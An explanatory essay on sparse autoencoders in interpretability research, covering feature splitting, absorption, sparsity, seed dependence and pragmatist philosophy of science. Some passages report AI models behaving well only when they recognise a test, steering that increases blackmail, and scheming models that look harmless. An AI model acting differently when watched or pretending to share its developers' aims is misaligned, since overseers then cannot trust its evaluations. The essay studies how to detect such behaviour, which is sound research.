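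So the narrower SAE was missing some concepts altogether. This still doesn't mean the SAEs conflict, since Leask and colleagues could turn each one into the next size up by adding the new latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. The error fell on average at both steps.

Some latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents in the narrower ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active at a time. The wider SAE is then sparser, but it has no latent for "blue" in general.

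To see how common such combinations were, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. It had to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

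The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts don't fully describe the Einstein latent. The model might also simply store related concepts in similar directions, in which case a shared component wouldn't show that it builds "Einstein" out of "scientist" and "German". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

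### Absorption

When a latent splits, the narrow latents together still cover what the broad one covered. Feature absorption is more troublesome, because the broad latent remains but doesn't activate in some cases that fit its label. The sparsity penalty causes absorption by favouring narrow latents, for the same reason as in the blackmail example.

Let *s* be the model's direction for "starts with S" and *w* its direction for the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. On the word "short", the activations are *s* + *w*. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction gives both the value 1, so the penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 2. But it could instead have a single latent that points in the combined direction (*s* + *w*)/√2, which also has length 1, and give it the value √2:

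√2 × (s + w)/√2 = s + w

The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty is only about 1.41, so training favours the combined latent. To get this lower penalty, the SAE must also keep its "starts with S" latent off whenever the word is "short".

This works because one concept implies the other. The combined latent can't represent *w* without *s*, but it never has to, since "short" always starts with S. If the two concepts occurred independently, the SAE would need another latent for the cases where *w* appeared alone.

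Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this on artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE learned a combined latent for the pair, and its latent for the common feature was active only when the rarer one was absent. At these frequencies, this absorption reduces the average penalty for the two features by about 10%, from 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 to 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27, even though the SAE describes the data worse.

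They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. After showing the model a couple of examples, they asked it for the first letters of words and looked for Gemma Scope latents that tracked each letter. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected its S. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the main latent was on other words, so it contributed roughly as much in the "starts with S" direction.

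To check that the model was using this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent. This weakened the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent did. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. So the model was getting the information that "short" starts with S from a latent that anyone would have labelled simply as "short".

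In an example of harmless splitting from the same collection, one SAE had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A researcher who wants both kinds of token can combine the two latents. To repair an absorbed latent, she would have to know every exception, which she can't learn from the passages that activate it. SAEs can therefore give conflicting evidence about, for example, whether the model registered the first letter of "short". The latents of an SAE that absorbed the letter suggest that it didn't, while those of an SAE that kept the two latents separate indicate that it did.

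Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including several hundred from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on two other models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. Researchers still rely on these first-letter tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a design for learning hierarchies of concepts, uses them to measure splitting and absorption. Exceptions are much harder to count for a concept such as deception, because people would first have to agree on every case of it.

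### Sparsity

Changing the L0 changes when a latent is active, even if its label stays the same. In the Gemma Scope SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents were seldom active on words starting with other letters, but they were also inactive on many words starting with the right one. With a high L0, they were active on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, which researchers usually treat as a matter of taste, has a correct value, which is the average number of concepts active in the model per input. An SAE with a lower L0 can't represent every active concept, so it mixes concepts that tend to occur together.

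They demonstrated this with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. The first was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then took an SAE that already had the right directions and continued training it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a bit of "not Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together.

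This mixing lowers the reconstruction error. On a larger artificial dataset with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, and the correct one had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore have rejected the correct SAE.

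An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected every latent. An SAE that started with a high L0 and gradually moved to the correct value learned the right features, but one that started with an L0 that was too low never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average similarity between an SAE's latents, since latents that share mixed-in concepts point in more similar directions. On their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 this method selected was also where sparse probing worked best, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging but indirect evidence that the latents at that setting are the right ones.

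### The random seed

Unlike width or L0, the random seed gives people no reason to prefer one setting to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. They paired each of the 32,768 latents in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

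By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. More training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher L0 reduced it. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of latents with a match. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

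Latents that recurred in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some that recurred in fewer runs also had excellent descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have found a latent for those citations or known that one was missing.

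Earlier work had found less dependence on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and other researchers found that more than 90% of latents recurred in SAEs trained on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, and confirm that ReLU SAEs overlap more than TopK ones.

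### Which latents recur

Comparing two SAEs can't show whether an unmatched latent is unique or just happened to be missing from the other run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each latent. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, trained on the seventh layer of GPT-2.

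On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in 5% or fewer). These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because this SAE is narrower and latents were matched using only the decoder. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

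The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, but in only 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

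In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, although many of the latents' descriptions still scored well for interpretability. Recurrence across seeds is therefore some evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors could describe positions on the same field differently, one by distances north and east and the other by distances along its diagonals. To test the idea, the researchers made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 on nearly every run. Features in the plane had a match only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did learn where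 the plane was.

In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. But this shared region has an effective dimension of around 460 out of 768, and two regions of that size would overlap a good deal even by chance. The researchers say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Where it does happen, the SAEs learn different concepts within the same region. Neither set of latents is a finer version of the other, so they differ in more than scale.

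### The design of the SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. (HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of L0.)

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
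| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |

The designs that reconstructed best were the least consistent, but this trade-off is avoidable. The researchers pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from those. The new SAE was more consistent than an ordinary TopK SAE and reconstructed about as well. The drawback is that this method requires training several other SAEs first.

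Designs also differ in which concepts they can represent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that every encoder assumes a certain geometry and finds the concepts that fit it. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it works well for a concept that such a boundary can separate from everything else. Suppose a model arranges cold, mild and hot weather in that order along a line. One latent can pick out hot weather and another cold, but no single latent can pick out mild weather, because one boundary can't exclude both extremes. TopK instead gives every input the same number of active latents, which fits badly if some concepts need one dimension and others need several.

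Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE whose latents respond to how close the activations are to a learned point, and it found concepts that the standard designs missed. A researcher who relies on one design may therefore get consistent results from every seed and still miss any concept that the design can't express. Agreement between designs with different assumptions would be better evidence than agreement between seeds.

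### The amount of training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues measured how closely SAEs trained on less data resembled a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They compared both SAEBench scores and the latents themselves, across four SAE designs and three language models.

Most of the scores hardly depended on the amount of training data. With only 5 million tokens, 1% of the full amount, reconstruction was slightly worse and sparse probing about the same. Absorption, automated interpretability and several other scores went up or down without a clear trend. The latents depended much more on the amount of data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore score similarly on a benchmark while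 having almost no latents in common.

Chanin's audit found that several of these scores can't reliably separate similar SAEs, which makes the result less surprising. The 29% overlap is also hard to judge on its own, because changing only the seed on Llama 3 8B reduced the overlap to 30%. An SAE trained on a tenth of the data may not differ from the reference much more than a second full-sized run would.

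Ghosh and colleagues prove that with enough data, the latents of the smaller run should converge on those of the larger one. But they assume that a single set of directions minimises the loss and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to a failure of the second assumption, because training can get stuck in one of the loss's many local minima. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right about shared regions, the first assumption fails too, and more data won't be enough to make the latents converge.

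### A theory that predicts what should stay the same

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also from October 2026, is more optimistic. Kenny Peng, who also led the position paper on discovery, wrote it with Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few directions, which they call atoms, from a large fixed set. They prove that if the atoms appear in enough different combinations, the set is unique in a fairly strong sense. No other set can describe every representation exactly with fewer atoms at a time, and any smaller set must sometimes use at least twice as many.

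A real SAE has far fewer latents than there are atoms. According to the theory, it should still learn true atoms, starting with the most common, if its L0 is about right. The paper compares this to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, she would need that word plus another for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would serve her better.

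This seems to contradict the absorption example, where the combined latent gave a lower loss, but the two cases differ partly in their activation values. In the absorption example, both features always had the value 1, so one latent could reproduce the pair exactly. If the two values vary separately, a single latent can match only one ratio between them, and the SAE has to accept some error or use two latents. The theory assumes that the values vary separately and that the SAE has enough active latents to use two.

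It makes three predictions, which the authors tested on two embedding models, from Google and Nvidia, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. The first is that many of a small SAE's latents should also appear in every larger SAE. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger sizes. This is consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that many of a wider SAE's latents were new, because a wider SAE can keep most of the old latents and add many more.

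The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share their common concepts. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of datasets, including a pair in which only one dataset came from Wikipedia. For PCA, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. As the theory predicts, latents that were common in both datasets were more likely to match.

The third and most unusual prediction is that a general latent that breaks up as the SAE gets wider should come back in a still wider one. With 512 latents, one latent for the initial letter "a" caught at least 88% of the cases beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, and the "a" latent caught only 24%, 34% and 39% of them, respectively, though it still caught every "ah". The general latent recovered at the largest widths.

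The researchers had used a higher L0 for the wider SAEs. When they gave the narrow SAEs the same high L0, the dip disappeared. An L0 that is too low may therefore cause many of the problems people have blamed on width. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most SAEs are too sparse, and it would also explain why Chanin and colleagues found the most absorption in SAEs that were both wide and sparse.

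These results support the theory, but they come from models that produce one list of numbers for a whole text, and activations inside a chat model may be less tidy. The 0.7 threshold is also low for this purpose. In the example with "short", the combined latent has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to the pure direction for "short", so it would count as a match. Some of the latents that persist may therefore have changed meaning in the way absorption predicts. The other measure, which compares when latents are active, gives somewhat lower figures, 60% and 66%.

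### Making the concepts consistent

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, try to remove the dependence on the seed. They suspect that the encoder causes this dependence, because it has to compute all the activation values in a single step. The values are therefore often poor, and training then uses them to adjust the directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. Like the method of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it searches for the best sparse values for each input.

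That earlier method did badly when there were many concepts, and ConSDL adds two corrections. One deals with a side effect of the sparsity penalty, which makes every active value too small. If a single latent of length 1 should have the value *x*, minimising

½(x − a)² + λa

gives *a* = *x* − λ rather than *x*. ConSDL therefore uses the penalty only to decide which latents are active and then recalculates their values without it. The other correction penalises latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction, so that the SAE doesn't waste latents on duplicates.

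On artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, ConSDL recovered nearly all the features under all 16 conditions tested. Ordinary SAEs did well when there were few features and all were about equally common, but failed when there were many or some were much rarer than others. On four vision and language models, ConSDL's directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its activation values were 35.9% more consistent. The comparison is with an average, so ConSDL's lead over the best of the six is smaller. ConSDL also takes more computation than an SAE because it searches for activation values separately for each input instead of running an encoder.

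Consistency is useful in itself because it lets other people check a result. Choi and colleagues found that it also went along with accuracy. Across their artificial experiments, the correlation between how well runs agreed and how well they matched the true features was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activation values. But they activated each feature independently of the others, so no feature implied another and training did not favor absorption. Where one concept implies another, absorption lowers the loss, and runs with different seeds can all make the same mistake. ReLU SAEs may be an example. They were the most consistent design on GPT-2, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they had the most absorption on Gemma-2-2B.

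## What does a pragmatist standard ask of a concept?

Two SAEs can have mostly different latents and still do equally well at a task. Whether the difference matters is partly a philosophical question. Pragmatists, whose tradition began in the United States in the 1870s, judge an idea by how it changes what people expect and do. Realists reply that a concept can also be right or wrong about the thing it describes, however useful it is.

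### Peirce, James and Chang

Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) set out the founding rule of pragmatism, that our idea of a thing is nothing more than our idea of the practical effects it could conceivably have. To call something hard, for example, is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains the meaning of a concept, in Peirce's view, as a list of conditional hypotheses. For a latent labelled "living room", the list might include "if the phrase appears in French, the latent will be active". The latent that Kantamneni and colleagues tested was not active on the French phrase, so anyone who relied on its label would have predicted this wrongly.

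Peirce's discussion of force resembles the problem of choosing latents. One acceleration can be the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, just as one list of activations can be the sum of different sets of latents. Physicists prefer the division in which each part follows a law. A similar argument favours separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" over the combined latent that absorption produces. Both sets give the same reconstruction, but only the separate latents allow a rule about first letters that has no exceptions. A pragmatist can therefore prefer one set of latents to another without claiming that it matches the model's own list of features.

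In *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture published in 1907, William James describes campers arguing about whether a man who walks around a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once the campers choose a meaning, they have nothing left to argue about. A dispute over whether a model has six concepts for coloured shapes or nine might be equally empty if both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

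But people can easily declare a dispute empty too soon. James approvingly cites the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought no experiment could show whether certain substances contained a wandering hydrogen atom or were mixtures of two compounds. In 1911 chemists separated one such substance, ethyl acetoacetate, into two forms, so the dispute did have testable consequences.

In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, James says that "useful because it is true" and "true because it is useful" mean the same thing. His example is a starving walker who finds a cow path and correctly believes that it leads to a house. The walker might not need this belief on another day, but James still thinks it worth having, because almost any fact may matter eventually. He also requires a theory to fit what people already know and to lead to something they can check. He lets elegance or economy decide only between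 theories that do both equally well. The sparsity penalty gives economy more influence than James would, since it can favour an absorbed latent over one that matches its label.

The philosopher Hasok Chang has developed pragmatism into a form of realism, most fully in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). Chang calls an activity operationally coherent if the things people do in it fit together well enough to achieve its aim. Something is real to the extent that people can rely on it in such activities. On this view, if auditors can use either of two SAEs to find a model's hidden objective, both sets of latents have some claim to be real, even if they differ. A latent's claim is weaker if relying on it misleads people, as relying on the "starts with S" latent would when the word is "short".

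### A narrow standard and a broad one

Pragmatism can support a narrow standard, where a tool has to beat a baseline on a stated task, or a broad one, where a concept has to make a difference somewhere in inquiry or action. Changing what a researcher expects from the next experiment is enough to meet the broad standard, which Peirce and James both support. Peirce counts effects in any circumstances that could arise, however improbable, and James counts ideas that help people intellectually as well as practically.

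The two standards treat discovery differently. For example, the finding that a language model chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing the line does not count in itself under the narrow standard, because there was no task and no baseline. But it does count under the broad standard, because it implies that removing the "rabbit" latent should change how the line ends.

The narrow and broad standards also treat instrument-dependence differently. Under the narrow standard, if two SAEs share few latents but detect harmful requests equally well, the difference between them doesn't matter. If one detects them better, that is a reason to use it, but not evidence that its concepts are the true ones. Under the broad standard, the difference matters if the two SAEs would lead a researcher to expect different results from the same experiment. She can then run the experiment to see which was right.

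The broad standard can be too easy to meet. Even the "Stark" latent from a random language model lets somebody predict that it will be active the next time "Stark" appears. To exclude such cases, a pragmatist has to ask what the latent helps people predict that they couldn't have predicted without it. A text search for "Stark" would have done just as well here. The broad standard therefore needs baselines too, but for predictions rather than task scores.

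### DeepMind's argument in 2025

Smith and colleagues argued for the narrow standard when they published their results on harmful intent. They thought SAEs were clearly far from finding a canonical set of true concepts, and said it was unclear whether such concepts exist. They also thought researchers might not need them, because a decent approximation could be enough to debug a mysterious failure or to tell whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

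The team still needed a way to tell whether work on SAEs was bringing such goals closer. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious tasks, they should enable researchers to do something new today. The team would also have been encouraged if an SAE had only come close to the baseline, provided it worked in a substantially different way. Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability as a whole is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

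This last step is the most doubtful, because some tools are of little use until they are very good. Suppose an audit succeeds only if 20 latents all match their labels, and each matches independently with probability 0.9. The audit then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), compared with about 82% if the probability rises to 0.99. Someone who tested the tool at 0.9 would probably have given up on it. Smith and colleagues accept that no single failure is strong evidence, since nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best. They argue instead that there have been few successes after so much work, which supports putting fewer resources into SAEs more strongly than any conclusion about what SAEs find.

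On this argument, instrument-dependence is not an objection by itself, because an approximation can be good enough without being unique. But absorption and the uninterpretability of weak activations could each still spoil an approximation. Smith and colleagues list both among the flaws that would stop SAEs from capturing the true concepts even if there were any.

### From one experiment to a research policy

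At the end of 2025, the same team set out a general policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Each project should have a "North Star" (a goal that would help advanced AI go well) and a proxy task (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal). Researchers should try the simplest methods first and move to complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

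The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well on them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for evaluation awareness by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. DeepMind's team notes that the direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour itself, but doesn't think this happened.

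The team also regrets how it judged SAEs in 2024, when it mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error meant. The team now considers SAEs a "powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but thinks someone who already knows what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

This policy is broader than the experiment on harmful intent. If a project's contribution is a method, the team considers comparison with baselines crucial. If its contribution is understanding, the proxy task can be a prediction that an intervention will have a certain effect. One project the team supervised used SAEs to study why models make things up. It found latents that seemed to be active only on names the model knew facts about, or only on names it didn't. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an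 answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance about simple questions. A discovery like this passes the team's test, even though the project didn't aim to beat a baseline.

The policy still has limits that Peirce and James did not impose. The understanding has to matter for safety, and the team aims to drop a line of exploration that shows no promise within about two weeks. It also wants researchers to validate their findings in terms that don't come only from interpretability. If the passages that most activate a latent suggest that it represents evaluation awareness, and researchers show that it has causal effects, the team considers this weaker evidence than finding that a vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail. This advice also reduces the problem of instrument-dependence, because a result about blackmail holds no matter how another SAE would divide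 up the activations.

### Replies to the policy

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that a scheming model may behave just like a harmless one, and that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. Gao agrees with DeepMind that research needs measurable feedback, but wants to measure understanding itself. One proposed test is to write explanations of when each feature is active, replace the model's activations with those the explanations predict, and check whether the model still performs as well. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

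Passing Gao's test would not show that a set of concepts was unique, since two different sets might both keep the model working. A commenter also doubted that full understanding of a large model is possible, because no person could take in all its detail. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for well-supported answers to particular questions, it is unclear why the approach should not be called pragmatic.

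*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises a different worry, about incentives. It argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate achievements, and that anyone who tries to do both will end up pursuing only the metric. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work while competing with people who use simpler methods, so work that improves understanding without improving the metric tends to end. DeepMind's policy partly addresses this by accepting correct predictions as well as scores, but scores are easier to compare, so the incentive to pursue them may remain.

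One commenter under Google DeepMind's post objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come from planning for impact. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both DeepMind and Gao, credits the pragmatic approach with tying research to real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

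### Hacking and intervention

Realists think an explanation needs more than accurate predictions and good scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. How well an explanation fits the model is therefore a well-defined question. So if two SAEs support contradictory accounts of the same computation, at least one account is wrong, even if both SAEs are useful. Two accounts at different levels of detail could both be right.

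The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a practical test for realism in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). In a search for quarks, physicists had changed the electric charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking argued that people are entitled to believe in electrons once they can use them like this to investigate something else. The experimenters have to understand the effects of their intervention well enough to rely on them, not just produce some effect.

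Steering with a latent can come close to passing this test. For example, the search that found the latents for known and unknown names did not use the model's refusals, yet changing those latents changed whether the model refused to answer. Many other latents do worse, because their labels poorly predict their effect on the output.

Even successful steering doesn't show that a latent has the model's own direction for a concept. Let *c* be the direction that really affects some behaviour, and let *u* be a direction at right angles to it that doesn't. Both have length 1. Now suppose that two SAEs have these latents:

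d₁ = (c + u)/√2

d₂ = (c − u)/√2

Adding √2 times either latent's direction moves the activations by one unit along *c*, so both latents steer the behaviour equally well. But their cosine similarity is zero, so they have nothing in common by the usual measure. The experiment is good evidence that something along *c* matters to the model, but it doesn't show that either latent is that thing, and in fact neither is.

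A test of several behaviours is harder to pass, because *u* may affect only one of them. In Anthropic's work on Claude, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from saying that it was being tested, but did not make it blackmail anyone. Researchers who had measured only what the model said about tests would have thought these vectors equivalent to the one that did increase blackmail.

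Hacking held that one can believe in electrons without believing any particular theory of them. Applied to SAEs, his view implies that researchers have no reason to doubt a cause they can reliably use just because their findings depend on the instrument, though this dependence is a reason to doubt that any one latent's direction and label describe the cause correctly.

### Wimsatt and agreement between methods

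William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, argued in a 1981 essay on robustness that people should trust what they can detect in several independent ways. A century earlier, Peirce had given the example of the speed of light, which astronomers and physicists measured by observing Jupiter's moons, the apparent shifts of the stars and beams of light on Earth. Their results differed at first but converged as each method improved.

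Peirce, who founded pragmatism, defined the real as the object of the opinion that all investigators would eventually reach. He was therefore stricter about results that depend on the instrument than most people who now call themselves pragmatic. His definition allows SAEs to give conflicting answers while the methods are immature. But if the answers to a question kept conflicting however much researchers improved the methods, none of them would correspond to anything real.

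The methods have to be independent because otherwise they can share the same mistakes. Suppose a method finds a real concept with a probability of 0.8 and produces a spurious one with a probability of 0.1. One detection then multiplies the odds that the concept is real by 8, and detections by two independent methods with these same rates multiply them by 64. If the second method always gives the same result as the first, its detection adds nothing and the figure is still 8. In this example, one method's failure to find the concept is weaker evidence than a detection, since it divides the odds by 4.5.

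SAEs that differ only in their random seed are far from independent, since absorption can cause the same errors in all of them. Agreement between an SAE and a linear probe is better evidence because the probe has no sparsity penalty, although both rely on the assumption that concepts are directions. An experiment on the model's behaviour shares fewer assumptions with the SAE. On Wimsatt's view, a latent that appears under only one setting needs support from more independent methods like these before anyone should believe in it, even if it is already useful.

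### Several correct classifications

Pluralists think that more than one classification can be correct. John Dupré argued in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that people can classify the same organisms in several ways, each based on real similarities, and that the best choice depends on their purpose. A cook who groups tomatoes with vegetables and a botanist who calls them fruit aren't contradicting each other. Chang, also a pluralist, thinks scientists benefit from keeping several systems of practice going at once. James had noticed that scientists were getting used to rival formulations, each useful from some point of view.

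A pluralist would expect different SAEs to find different concepts if activations have many real similarities and each SAE picks out some of them. Both ways of dividing up the coloured shapes could then be right.

But a classification can still be wrong. If an SAE's "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the SAE hasn't found an alternative concept of starting with S. A researcher could change the label to "starts with S, except for words that have their own latent". This would be accurate, but the exceptions would come from the sparsity penalty, not from how the model spells. Pluralism allows two different sets of latents to be correct, but researchers still have to show that each reflects real similarities in the model.

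### Steinle and deliberate variation

*Entering New Fields* (1997), by the historian of science Friedrich Steinle, gives researchers a reason to welcome some instrument-dependence. It describes exploratory experiments, in which scientists without a settled theory vary the conditions systematically to learn which ones matter. In the 1730s, for example, Charles Dufay rubbed a wide range of materials to electrify them. He saw that some attracted each other and others repelled, and only then concluded that there were two kinds of electricity.

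On Steinle's account, a change in the latents when the settings change is itself a finding. In the 2026 tests of atomic features, for example, the researchers had to vary L0 and width separately to learn that the break-up of the general "a" latent depended on L0.

Google DeepMind also allows exploration, but expects it to lead to a prediction or an objective task fairly soon. The team accepts that short time limits may make the field miss some important discoveries. It still recommends such limits because it thinks too many researchers already prefer open-ended work.

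Varying an SAE's settings can also teach researchers more about the SAE than about the model. They can check for this by making the same changes to SAEs trained on a model with random weights. If the latents change in the same way, the pattern comes from the SAE or the text rather than from what the model learned.

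## For which uses does dependence on settings still matter?

Even if an SAE only has to be useful, it may still matter that another SAE would have found different concepts, depending on what people go on to claim. The table compares four uses.

| Use | What people assert | What another SAE could change | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | It sorts new cases correctly | The error rate | New labelled data |
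| Hypothesis about texts | Texts with a named concept tend to have some outcome | Which hypotheses come up | Annotating new texts |
| Account of how a model computes | The model uses a certain concept | The number of parts and their labels | Other SAEs, or a method without one |
| Claim of absence | The model is not representing a concept | Whether a latent would have been active | Cases where the concept is known to be present |

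### Classifiers

A team that wants to detect harmful requests can train probes on the latents of several SAEs and keep whichever probe does best on held-out examples. Width and L0 are then settings to tune, like the strength of the penalty on a probe's weights. Different latents often work equally well. Before retraining their SAEs on chat data, Smith and colleagues tried replacing various shares of the latents with fresh ones. This made no significant difference to how well the probes detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

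The team needs another set of data for the final test, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose it tries 40 SAEs, each giving a detector with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores the detectors on 500 examples. If their errors are independent, the best detector will score about 93% on those examples but only about 90% on new data.

Dependence on settings causes trouble only if the chosen detector fails on data that the team didn't test, as the "living room" latent did on French text. Another SAE might have had a latent that worked in both languages, but the team would have found the problem by testing on French, without comparing SAEs.

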